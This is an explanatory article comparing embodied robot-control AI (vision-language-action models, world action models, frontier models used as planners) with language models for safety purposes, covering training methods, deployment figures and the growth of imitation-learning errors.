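# AI trained on video, sensor data, simulation and recorded actions: how it differs from language models for safety

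## What embodied AI is and how it differs from a language model

Embodied AI, or physical AI, senses the physical world and acts on it through a machine such as a car, a robot arm or a humanoid (a robot shaped roughly like a person). A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text, whereas an embodied system takes in camera images, distances and the angles of its own joints, and produces movement. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, distinguishes embodied AI from purely digital AI by its consequences, since a mistake in perception or planning can cause an accident or an injury as well as a poor result. The survey defines embodied AI very broadly, from simple systems such as door locks that recognise faces, through museum guide robots, to self-driving cars, robot arms and humanoids, which can hurt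 somebody just by moving.

AI safety research has mostly developed around language models. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute (a nonprofit founded in 2026), argues that this work does not automatically cover machines that move. Whether this is right depends on where embodied systems get their capabilities, how people measure those capabilities, and how the systems fail.

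### One cycle of a warehouse arm

A robot arm, for example, might pick metal brackets out of a bin and put them on a conveyor belt. One camera hangs over the bin and another is mounted on the arm's wrist. Sensors in the joints and gripper measure each joint's angle and how hard the gripper is squeezing. The camera images and sensor readings at any instant form a long list of numbers called the observation.

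The observation goes into the policy together with an instruction, say "put the bracket on the belt". A policy is the learned function that turns what a machine senses, plus an instruction, into its next movements. In symbols, with o for the observation at time t and ℓ for the instruction:

π(oₜ, ℓ) = (aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁)

Each a is a target, for example an angle for every joint and a width for the gripper. The k targets form an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the policy outputs at once. If k is 50 and the arm works through 50 targets a second, one chunk lasts one second. A conventional motor controller, with no learned components, then drives each joint towards its target. The arm moves, the bracket slides or tips over, the cameras record the changed scene, and the next cycle starts from there.

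Engineers call this closed-loop operation. Each action changes what the system senses next, so errors affect its later inputs. Suppose the gripper comes down a centimetre too far left and knocks the bracket against the wall of the bin. The next image shows the bracket in its new position. If the training recordings included brackets lying like that, the policy will probably correct the error. If they did not, the arm faces distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Its next movement may then be worse and leave the scene even less like the recordings. A chatbot answering a single question doesn't have this problem, because a wrong answer doesn't change its input.

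While the arm works through a one-second chunk of targets, it is acting on a picture that is up to a second old. If somebody reaches into the bin halfway through, the picture doesn't show them. A developer can shorten the chunk or have the system replace it early, but the policy must then be fast enough to run more often.

Repetition also turns a small error rate into many mistakes. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a machine that acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. Some will be minor, such as a crooked bracket, but the 99% figure doesn't show how many will be worse.

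### Where the behaviour comes from

Developers train such a policy on data instead of writing it by hand. One kind of training data is the action trace, a time-stamped recording of sensor readings and the movements made by a robot or a person, such as a driver. To record a trace for the arm, a person usually steers it through the task remotely, which is called teleoperation.

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes how a program then trains a model on the recording. The program gives the model the camera images and the state of the robot at one moment, and the model predicts the next action, for example as a set of joint angles. The program compares the prediction with what the person did and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. This is behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations.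 A language model learns in much the same way, by predicting what comes next, but it learns from text that already existed rather than from demonstrations that had to be recorded.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, without needing demonstrations. The arm might earn one point for every bracket that reaches the belt and lose five for every one it drops, and the training program makes the movements that earned more points more likely. Early on, nearly every attempt fails, which is one reason to run the attempts in a physics simulator, where dropping a bracket damages nothing.

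A conventional simulator uses equations that people wrote. A world model instead learns to predict what will happen next, often as video, given the current scene and an action. Developers can use a world model to train other AI systems. The Chinese company Baidu trains its fleet of driverless taxis with Apollo World, an AI model that simulates the road environment, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026).

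The usefulness of all these sources depends on the embodiment, meaning a particular robot body with its joints, sensors and limits. Any language model can use the same sentence equally well, but a recording of seven joint angles from one arm is of no direct use to an arm with six joints, or to one with the same joints and a weaker gripper. Potter says the main attraction of teleoperation is that the data match what the robot can do, because they came from that robot.

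### From separate modules to one model

For decades, engineers built machines like the bracket-picking arm as a chain of separate programs, usually called a modular pipeline. A perception program turned the camera images into a list of objects and their positions, such as a bracket, its angle and the wall of the bin. A planning program used the list to compute a path for the gripper that touched nothing else. A control program turned the path into motor commands.

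A person could understand what each program passed to the next. When the arm hit the wall of the bin, an engineer could check the list to see whether the perception program had put the wall in the wrong place or the planner had ignored it. But the list held only the kinds of objects that somebody had thought to include, and a bracket inside a torn plastic bag might not be one of them.

Machine learning was first used in robotics to train a separate policy for each task. The Physical AI Safety Institute gives the examples of a policy that stitches wounds and one that climbs stairs, neither of which could do the other's job. It says that since late 2023, start-ups and established companies have been spending billions of dollars on general models that take an instruction in plain language, such as "unload the truck", and produce the movements. Developers train these models end to end, which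 means that they adjust one network as a whole to turn images into movements. No engineer assigned meanings to the network's internal numbers, so there is no list to consult to find out why a robot's arm hit a wall.

Some of the older design remains. The bracket-picking arm still has its conventional motor controller, and a developer can add a safety filter after the policy. This filter is a separate component that checks each proposed movement and changes or blocks it if it would break a limit.

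By the Institute's count, companies had raised over $18.7 billion for such general models and the humanoids that run them by the middle of 2026, while funding dedicated to their safety "rounds to zero". The Institute is raising money for that safety work, so it has a financial interest in this comparison. It acknowledges that extensive research on robot safety goes back decades, but says this research deals with narrow machines, for which "safe" has a clear definition, such as not colliding with anyone who steps into a factory robot's workspace.

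### The comparison with a language model

| | Language model | Embodied model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of training data | Text that people had already written, mostly for other purposes | Action traces that somebody has to record, along with video, simulation and the machine's own practice |
| Output | Words, code, commands to software | Joint angles, grip force, steering, braking |
| Time limit | A late answer costs the user some patience | A late movement meets a scene that has already changed |
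| Reversing an error | Often possible: a person can discard a bad draft before acting on it | Often impossible: the part has broken or the car has hit something |
| Where computation runs | For the leading models, on the developer's remote servers | Largely on the machine itself |
| Cost of a test | Low: software can run thousands of tests side by side | High: a machine, floor space, a person to reset the scene, sometimes repairs |

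The best-known difference is in data. Potter cites an estimate that the world has around 300 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of good, accessible text, and says that robotics has no equivalent public stock of data.

How quickly an embodied system must react affects where its model can run. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers three metres in a tenth of a second. Sending a signal to a distant server and back can take up much of that time, and the connection can fail. The Physical AI Safety Institute says self-driving cars plan and steer with onboard computers because of these delays and dropped connections, and it expects other robots to do the same. A company that keeps its language model on its own servers can screen every request and cut off users who abuse it. But anyone who has a robot with an onboard model also has the model, and the Institute expects such systems to be harder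 to protect against hacking and misuse.

Developers make language models refuse harmful requests partly by training and testing them on a very broad range of situations. The Institute points out that each situation takes more money and labour to set up for a robot, so robots will be trained and tested on fewer of them. A simulator lowers the cost, but it helps only if what happens in it resembles what happens in a real warehouse.

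### Where the two overlap

The differences in the table are smaller than they look, because many embodied models begin as something very like a chatbot. A vision-language-action model (VLA), for example, starts as a model trained on images and text and is further trained to output robot movements. In one popular recipe, which the Institute's white paper sets out, a developer reassigns the tokens that the model uses least to stand for movements, then trains it on teleoperated recordings to output those tokens at the right moments. A network that could have captioned a photograph of the bin now outputs codes for the joints of the arm, and it keeps some of its general knowledge of the world.

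Language models now work in loops too. A coding agent runs a program, reads the error message, edits the code and runs it again, so its mistakes show up in its later inputs, as the displaced bracket does in the arm's. Its errors are not always reversible either, since an agent with the right permissions can delete a database or send money to the wrong account. But people can usually prepare for a software agent's mistakes more easily. A developer can let the agent work on a copy of the database and restore the copy if something goes wrong. A person needs a few minutes to put back a real bin of brackets, and a real pedestrian can't be copied or restored.

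The line between embodied AI and language models is also shifting. The white paper from mid-2026 stated that developers do not use language models to control robots directly, because the results are poor. By November, Rachman and colleagues were describing the "astonishing ability" of general-purpose frontier models to run robots, though the evidence they link to is Google's own account of its Gemini models. If they are right, some future robots will run on the same model that answers questions on a phone, and the difference will be what the model is connected to.

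### Deployment in late 2026

Most robots at work today belong to an earlier generation that repeats one job, such as spraying paint on car bodies. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. It also counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, of which the largest group, 117,000, went into transport and logistics. Both counts define robots by what they do, so they don't show how many run a learned policy. Rachman and colleagues list warehouse robots that sort small goods and shift pallets among the newer machines already in service, but describe the more versatile AI robots as still "glitchy".

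Robotaxis are the embodied AI that most people are likely to meet. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was operating in 15 American cities at the end of October (Hong, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). The forecasting site FutureSearch quotes a company spokesperson's figure of "over half a million trips each week" from 17 November. A safety recall that month covered Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo had also stopped all its driverless freeway rides after California banned them in the state (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

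Driverless cars still sometimes get help from people. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) used the state regulator's data to count 161,824 stops in the third quarter at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car, or about 4 for every 100 rides.

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October. These range from cities where the cars are only being tested to cities with a full driverless service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), a Chinese business analysis. In Wuhan, long the company's showcase, Baidu suspended paid rides after a number of cars broke down in service at the end of March. In November it was running road tests there to prepare for a return in stages.

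Humanoids are still few compared with the 5 million industrial robots, but manufacturers are shipping more of them each year. Fortune (2026), using figures from the research firm Omdia, reported just over 13,000 shipped in 2025. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, and its total for the first nine months, reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), is above 38,000. Figures from the research firm IDC, reported in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), imply a slightly higher world total for the first half, about 24,000. Forecasts for the whole year differ far more. Counterpoint Research expected over 50,000, while Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000. To reach the higher number, manufacturers would have to ship about 44,000 humanoids in the last quarter,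 after 16,000 in the third.

Few of these humanoids handle parts or goods. DIGITIMES attributes the third-quarter growth mainly to shops, theme parks and other public venues. Counterpoint Research put manufacturing at 13% of shipments in the first half of the year, or roughly 2,900 humanoids, and warehousing and logistics at 5%, or roughly 1,100. It expected more industrial pilot projects to turn into large orders before the end of the year.

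## Three ways to build a model that controls a robot

Developers occasionally train a general robot policy from scratch, but most start with a model that has already been trained on other data (pretrained). For the bracket-picking arm, a developer could turn a model that describes photographs into a vision-language-action model (VLA). They could also turn a video generator into a world action model (WAM), which predicts the robot's actions together with future video or another representation of the future. Or they could connect an unmodified frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time, to the arm and let it plan, write code or send commands to a lower-level controller.

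The choice among these three approaches determines how much general knowledge the system has before anyone records a demonstration. It also determines which parts of the system process language, and those are the parts where most existing AI safety methods work.

### Vision-language-action models

RT-2, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, was an early VLA that output movements as text tokens. If a developer divides each joint's range into 256 steps and assigns a token to each step, a movement of the whole arm becomes a short string of tokens.

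*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a VLA uses the general knowledge it keeps. A robot told to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift can do so without any demonstration involving her, because the VLA learned from the web what she looks like and from robot recordings how to move a can. But it fails at "untie the shoelace" if the recordings contain nothing similar.

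Tokens are a slow way to control a robot because a language model normally produces them one at a time. An action chunk of 50 steps for seven joints contains 350 numbers. At one token per number, the network would run 350 times to produce a movement that might last a second. Some developers compress the strings of tokens. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, added a separate network for movements to its π0 model and kept it in later versions.

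*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes one of those versions. The model has about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Around 4 billion are in the backbone, which started as Gemma 3, a Google model that takes in images and text and produces text. Another 860 million are in the action expert, the smaller network that outputs the movements.

The backbone receives up to six frames, taken one second apart, from each of up to four cameras, along with the positions of the robot's joints. It also receives a text prompt that contains much more than the task. For a robot peeling vegetables, the prompt might give the next step ("pick up the peeler"), how long the whole job should take, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot makes a mistake. During training, these labels describe what happened in each recording, so the model can learn from clumsy and failed attempts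 without treating them as good examples. When the robot is in use, the developers always set the quality to 5 and the mistake label to "false".

Two other models can supply parts of the prompt. A high-level policy, built like π0.7, writes the next step in plain language. An image generator produces subgoal images, which show what the cameras should see a few seconds later if all goes well. These images can show details that the text doesn't specify, such as how the gripper should hold a fridge handle.

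Training adjusts the parameters to maximise this quantity:

max E[ log π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ | oₜ₋ₘ, …, oₜ, Cₜ) ]

The a's are the recorded movements from time t to h steps later. The o's are the observations from m steps before t up to t, and C is the prompt. π is the probability the policy gives those movements, given those observations and the prompt, and E is the average over all the recordings. Training therefore makes the recorded movements as probable as possible. A language model's pretraining maximises the same kind of quantity, with the next token in place of the movements.

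The formula doesn't measure whether the vegetable got peeled or anybody was hurt. π0.7 can get that information only through the choice of recordings and the labels in the prompt, which cover speed, quality and mistakes.

### How flow matching produces a movement

The action expert produces its chunk by flow matching, a method that developers also use to generate images. It is useful when demonstrators did the same task in different ways. Suppose a post stands between the bin and the conveyor belt, and half of the demonstrators steered the arm round it to the left and half to the right. A network that learned to output the single path with the smallest average error would learn the average of the two paths and drive the arm into the post.

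Flow matching begins with random numbers and gradually turns them into one plausible movement. During training, the program takes a recorded chunk a and a random chunk z and mixes them:

x = s·a + (1 − s)·z

The number s lies between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the recording). The network receives the mixture x and must predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the recording. If a joint's recorded target is 30 degrees and the random number is 10, the halfway mixture (s = 0.5) is 20 and the correct prediction is 30 − 10 = +20.

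When the robot is working, there is no recording to copy, so the action expert starts from noise, predicts a direction, moves the numbers a little way along it and repeats. π0.7 takes five of these steps. In the one-joint example, perfect predictions would move the target from 10 to 14, 18, 22, 26 and finally 30 degrees. With the post in the way, the first prediction may point between the two paths. But once the numbers are slightly closer to the left path, later predictions move them further left, and the finished movement goes round the post on that side.

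Each step requires running the action expert again, which adds delay. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the movements the robot has just made instead of from noise. Ai and colleagues deal with delay by simulating up to 240 milliseconds of it in training, for a robot that receives 50 targets a second. Their robots also carry out only 15 or 25 of the 50 steps in a chunk before switching to a new chunk.

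Training corrects a network by sending signals called gradients backwards from an error to the parameters that contributed to it. In π0.7, the action expert takes the backbone's internal activity as input, but the developers stop the action expert's gradients from reaching the backbone. The backbone learns instead by predicting the movements as compressed tokens, much as RT-2 did, an approach Ai and colleagues describe as comparatively stable. They call this training method knowledge insulation because it is meant to protect what the backbone learned from images and text.

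The protection is only partial, because training the backbone to predict movement tokens still changes its parameters. A developer therefore can't assume that π0.7 retains every behavior Google trained into Gemma, including any tendency to refuse harmful requests.

### World action models

Ye and colleagues argue that VLAs lack knowledge of how objects move because their pretraining uses still images. Photographs and captions can teach a model what a shoelace looks like, but not how it moves when somebody pulls one end. Video shows this, and the internet has a lot of video.

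Their model, DreamZero, comes from the chip company NVIDIA. It started as Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video generator that turns a still image into a clip. The researchers then trained it on about 500 hours of teleoperation with the AgiBot G1, a wheeled robot with two arms, in 22 places including homes, restaurants and supermarkets. DreamZero learned to generate the next stretch of video and the matching movements together. In probability terms:

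p(future video, movements | past video, instruction, joints) = p(future video | past video, instruction, joints) × p(movements | past and future video, joints)

The term before the multiplication sign is video prediction, which predicts what the cameras will show over the next second or two, given an instruction such as "put the bracket on the belt". The term after it is inverse dynamics, which predicts the joint movements that would produce what the cameras are predicted to show, such as the gripper closing on the bracket. Engineers call it inverse because ordinary dynamics goes from a movement to its result.

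In this equation, the instruction affects the movements only by changing the predicted video. But DreamZero uses a single network to predict both the video and the movements. The network learns the two together by flow matching, because Ye and colleagues expect this to keep the movements in line with the video. While the robot works, the system replaces each stretch of predicted video with what the cameras recorded, so that prediction errors don't accumulate.

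The researchers tested DreamZero on ten tasks that were not in its training data, including ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. It made 39.5% progress on average. VLAs trained first on thousands of hours of other robot data, and then on the same 500 hours, made 16.3%. NVIDIA's claim that its design more than doubles performance on new tasks is based on this comparison.

The progress measure gives credit for partly finished tasks, and the VLAs earned some of that credit by reaching for objects regardless of the instruction. On a different robot, a single Franka arm, the researchers also reported how often each model completed an unseen task. DreamZero succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%), while the two VLAs succeeded in 5 and 3. DreamZero still failed most of its attempts, and with so few successes the size of its lead is very uncertain. The VLAs were Physical Intelligence's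 π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6, so the results don't show how DreamZero compares with π0.7.

A video generator can also learn from video that comes with no record of a robot's movements. Ye and colleagues filmed 12 minutes of people and 20 minutes of another robot doing nine of the unseen tasks, and used the clips to train only the video prediction. Average progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3% with the human video and to 55.4% with the robot video. The standard errors are between 8 and 10 percentage points, so chance could explain much of either gain. If the effect is real, it would greatly increase the supply of training data, because video of people doing things is far more plentiful than robot recordings.

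Generating video takes a lot of computation. A simple version of DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds to produce a 1.6-second chunk of movements. The researchers let the robot carry out one chunk while the system computed the next, spread the work over two processors and reused some intermediate results. They also retrained the network to turn noise into movements in a single step. Together, these changes cut the time to about 150 milliseconds, or roughly seven chunks a second. In a table-clearing test, the single-step version made 74% progress, compared with 83% for the slower four-step version.

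Even then, DreamZero needed two of NVIDIA's GB200 data-centre chips. Ye and colleagues note that current VLAs can run at over 20 Hz on consumer graphics cards.

### Whether the robot needs the video

Some developers have tried to avoid this problem by training their models to predict video but skipping that step when the robot is working. On familiar tasks, these models do about as well as models like DreamZero.

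Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, tested whether this shortcut has a hidden drawback. They trained two versions of one model with the same data and the same 5-billion-parameter video generator. The first version could use its prediction of the future when choosing movements, and the second could not. In simulated tasks like those in training, the first succeeded 97.8% of the time and the second 96.9%. When the researchers changed conditions such as the lighting, the camera angle or the robot's starting position, the success rates fell to 67.7% and 53.8%.

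The gap was much wider on tasks for which the models had seen video but no recorded movements. The version that used its predictions succeeded 69.9% of the time, and the other 5.9%. This supports Ye and colleagues' view that a robot can learn a task from video, provided it still predicts the future while performing it. Without video of the new tasks, the two versions succeeded only 6.3% and 2.1% of the time. Zhou and colleagues used a smaller model than DreamZero and counted only completed tasks, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to expect a WAM to perform unfamiliar tasks reliably.

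The study also found that the robot doesn't need a finished video. The researchers ran the video network only once, with pure noise where the future frames would go, and passed its internal activity to the action expert. This gave nearly all of the benefit. Running the nine further passes that turn the noise into clear pictures added at most 1.8 percentage points, and made the result slightly worse in one test. The benefit apparently comes from the network's internal preparation for predicting the future.

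Zhou and colleagues built a model on this principle. It produces a chunk in 75 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card, compared with 287 milliseconds for the version that generates the video. It also did better under simulated changes in conditions, scoring 79.5%. In a test with a real two-armed robot, video of an untrained task raised its success rate on that task from 2.2% to 87.8%. But π0.5, a VLA with extensive pretraining on robot data, scored 84.4% under the same simulated changes, so a large stock of robot recordings can evidently provide much of the same robustness.

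Faster WAMs are harder to check for safety. With DreamZero, a person or another program could check the predicted video before the robot moves. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) point out in *From World Models to World Action Models* that designs which pass internal features to the policy, instead of finished video, are harder to inspect. Developers still have a strong reason to choose these designs, because Zhou and colleagues found them faster and at least as capable.

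### General models that plan, write code or steer

A frontier model already has wide knowledge, can hold a conversation and can use software tools. One way to use it in a robot is as a planner that gives instructions to a VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes such a pair from Google DeepMind. Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") takes the user's request, monitors the room through the cameras and works out the steps. It passes each step to a VLA, which produces the movements. The planner then checks whether the step succeeded. For the bracket-picking arm, the planner might detect that a bracket had fallen on the floor and instruct the VLA to fetch it before continuing.

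Parada says ER 2 can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. It can also coordinate several robots. The planner doesn't have to compute every joint angle, but Hansen and Xu (2026) stress in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it must time its reasoning to match the physical world.

A planner does not always improve the VLA below it. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, language models supervised a VLA that controlled a simulated arm in a kitchen. The models could accept or override the movements it proposed. Overall, the pair did worse than the VLA alone, though only slightly worse with the best models. The strongest models helped on tasks that the VLA could not do alone.

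The same study also tested giving language models more direct control. They could set joint forces or hand movements themselves, or write a Python program to do it. Without a VLA, the best model completed only 5.5% of the kitchen tasks. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the model was computing. Balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce one every few seconds.

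Much of this was soon out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that within days an OpenAI employee had used it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests of the model on a real two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. When GPT-6 Astra steered the arms directly using camera images, it picked out the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. When it could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test, so the menu was evidently a worse way to connect the model to the robot. Each attempt with direct steering cost about $5.

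量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test in which the robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks 30 times each on real two-armed robots. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded 19.6% of the time. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% and became the first model in the test to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, combines results from several benchmarks and ranks GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 above every model designed specifically for robots.

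*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what such models can do with a whole body. The testing firm connected language models to a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models worked as coding agents, so they could write and run programs to control the robot. The ten tasks ranged from playing a tune on a toy piano to fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor.

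For each task, a model got five practice attempts, during which it could write notes and code. The model's parameters didn't change, and only those files carried over to the test. The test used ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of the 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol completed 41. GPT-6.2 Astra got full marks on the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. Every model steered the robot to its destination in every walking test. But together the models loaded a dish into a dishwasher in only 5 of 90 attempts, and they never got any laundry into the washing machine. The models were good at working out what to do and at some precise movements, but poor at handling awkward objects.

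Although these results look far better than the humanoid's failure to stand up in Berman and colleagues' study four months earlier, the tasks were different. Berman and colleagues also found that a model's score depends as much on the robot and the type of control as on the model. The comparison between frontier models and VLAs has the same problem. A language model's high score may partly reflect good tools, or extra time to compute while a simulation is paused or an arm is stationary.

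The boundaries between the designs are also blurring. π0.7 is a VLA, but it can use a planner and pictures of the future. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) lists both world action models and agents that write robot code among the tools NVIDIA introduced in November. A company could easily combine all three designs, with a frontier model writing a program that calls a WAM.

### Where language ends and movement begins

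| | Parts that handle language | Parts that handle only movement | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA (π0.7) | The backbone, and the high-level policy that writes the next step | The action expert and the motor controller | VLAs can run on the robot, as Google's On-Device 2 does |
| WAM (DreamZero) | The text encoder and the shared network, which outputs no text | The motor controller | DreamZero needs data-centre chips; Zhou and colleagues' smaller model needs one consumer graphics card |
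| Frontier model | The whole model, with its notes and code | Any VLA, walking policy or motor controller that it calls | The largest models run on remote servers; the controllers can run on the robot |

Existing safety methods can check text most easily. A program can read π0.7's next-step instruction, or a frontier model's code, before the robot moves. Docca describes such code as interpretable, which is an advantage over a list of joint angles. But "put the bracket on the belt" is a harmless sentence whether the arm sets the bracket down gently or slams it onto somebody's fingers. The action expert determines which happens, and it outputs only numbers. Checking those numbers requires limits on speed, force and distance rather than a filter for harmful language.

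DreamZero outputs only video and movements, so it can't refuse an instruction in words or explain what it is doing. Its developer could add a language model to screen the instructions, but that model would not have access to the movements that follow.

Pairing a planner with a VLA splits the information needed to judge an action. The planner has the user's whole request and may recognise that heating a sealed can is dangerous. The VLA may receive only "put the can on the stove". The planner's refusal protects people only if every command has to pass through the planner. Anyone with direct access to the VLA can give it the same command, and that access is easier to get when the VLA runs on a machine they own.

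The division also affects how fast each part can react. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, attributes delays in robots controlled by language models to slow reasoning and limited internet speed. Google offers ER 2 as an online service, while On-Device 2 is for robots that must work without a connection. Parada says that ER 2 can detect people nearby and safely stop a robot if somebody comes too close. But if the connection fails as a worker reaches into the bin, an online planner can't send the stop command, so something on the robot itself has to stop the arm.

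## Learning from recorded actions

VLAs and WAMs both learn to move a robot mainly by copying action traces, much as a language model learns by copying text. Copying has two weaknesses that matter more in a robot than in a chatbot. Small errors can grow while the robot is running, and the policy can learn to respond to the wrong things.

### How people record actions

Teleoperation gives the fullest record of what a robot did, and some companies run large halls where people steer robots through tasks. Potter points out that this is expensive because it ties up both a robot and a person, and believes that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. The operator also often can't feel what the gripper is touching, so an operator watching through a camera may not notice a bracket slipping until it falls, while someone holding it by hand would notice and squeeze harder.

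A hand-held gripper removes the need for a robot during recording. The person picks up the brackets with a copy of the robot's gripper that has a camera attached, and software works out from the video how the gripper moved. Wearable versions strap to the hand or arm. The person can feel some resistance through the device, but the recording doesn't include it unless the device has force sensors. The recording also doesn't show whether the robot could make the same movement, since a human wrist may reach angles that the robot's arm can't.

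Body-worn cameras are simpler still, because people can wear them during ordinary work. But a video of a hand contains no commands for a robot's gripper. A developer must either estimate the hand's movements from the images or use the video only to train a model to predict what happens next, as Ye and colleagues did with DreamZero.

Recorded actions are easier to collect for cars, because people already drive them. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained an early Waymo driving model on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving. Each example contained overhead images showing the lanes, traffic lights, speed limit, planned route, other road users and the car's own recent path. The model had to predict the path the human driver took next.

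For the bracket-picking arm, each training example pairs an observation and an instruction with the chunk of movements that the person made next. A 20-second demonstration recorded at 50 targets a second has 1,000 points where an example could begin, although neighbouring examples are almost identical.

Even if a sensor records force or sound, the model may have no way to use that data. Poria, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models*, note that most such models take in only images and text. They also list variation in robots, camera positions and the people collecting the data as sources of noise.

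None of these methods records the demonstrator's reasons. If a log shows a car slowing down near a parked van, the driver may have noticed a child behind it, or a pothole, or may always slow down there. The model has to predict the same movement in each case.

### How small errors grow

Behavioural cloning trains a policy on situations that the demonstrator reached. Once the policy is in control, its own movements determine which situations come next.

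Suppose that the policy has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step, as long as the situation resembles the recordings, and that the task lasts T steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the machine somewhere no demonstrator went, and the policy gets every later step wrong. A mistake at step 1 then spoils T steps, a mistake at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. The first mistake happens at any particular step with a probability of at most ε, so:

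expected bad steps ≤ εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε ≈ εT²/2

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound as εT², a result from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. It also points to problems in which errors do grow with the square of the length, T.

If a policy has a 0.1% chance of error at each step and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds of movement for the arm, is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A policy that recovered immediately from each error would average one bad step per run, while one that never recovered would average 368. In a task half as long, the policy that never recovered would average 107 bad steps, so doubling the length more than triples the number.

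Ross and Bagnell developed a remedy with Gordon called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A developer trains a policy on demonstrations, runs it and records the situations it reaches. An expert supplies the correct action for each one. The developer adds these corrections to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined data and repeats the process. If the arm has knocked a bracket against the wall of the bin, the next policy's training data will include an example of how to respond.

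With enough rounds, the number of extra bad steps is at most about uεT, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best policy on the combined data, and u is the largest number of bad steps that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs ten steps to recover, u is about 10, and uεT in the example above is 10 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 10 bad steps.

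The total error now grows in proportion to the length of the task, T, but only if the expert can recover from mistakes. If a car has gone off a bridge, no expert can bring it back, and u can be as large as T. Ross and colleagues then cannot guarantee any improvement over plain copying. DAgger also requires a developer to let an imperfect policy run, which is much easier when working with brackets than when driving among pedestrians.

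### Why text is more forgiving

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a language model's long answers need not suffer from the same growth in errors, even though each token the model writes becomes part of its input.

Their result is that, under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations needed for a given performance doesn't depend on the length of the task. The model has to be trained with the log loss, which language models already use. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's action. The same parameters also have to handle every step, some setting of those parameters has to reproduce the expert, and the total reward for a run has to have a fixed ceiling.

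The reasoning is simplest when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose a developer is choosing among M policies, one of which would depart from the expert somewhere in a run with probability p. The chance that this policy matches the expert in all n recorded runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ. Any policy with p much larger than ln(M)/n is therefore unlikely to match every recording. With a million policies and 1,000 recordings, that threshold is 1.4% of runs. The length of a run doesn't appear in the formula because a departure at any step is enough to reject the policy. But if reward accumulates at every step without a cap, the possible loss grows in proportion to length, as it does with DAgger.

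Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated walker, an Atari game and text generation. Performance did not get worse as length increased in the walking task or the game. It was also largely independent of length for text, though those results were less clear.

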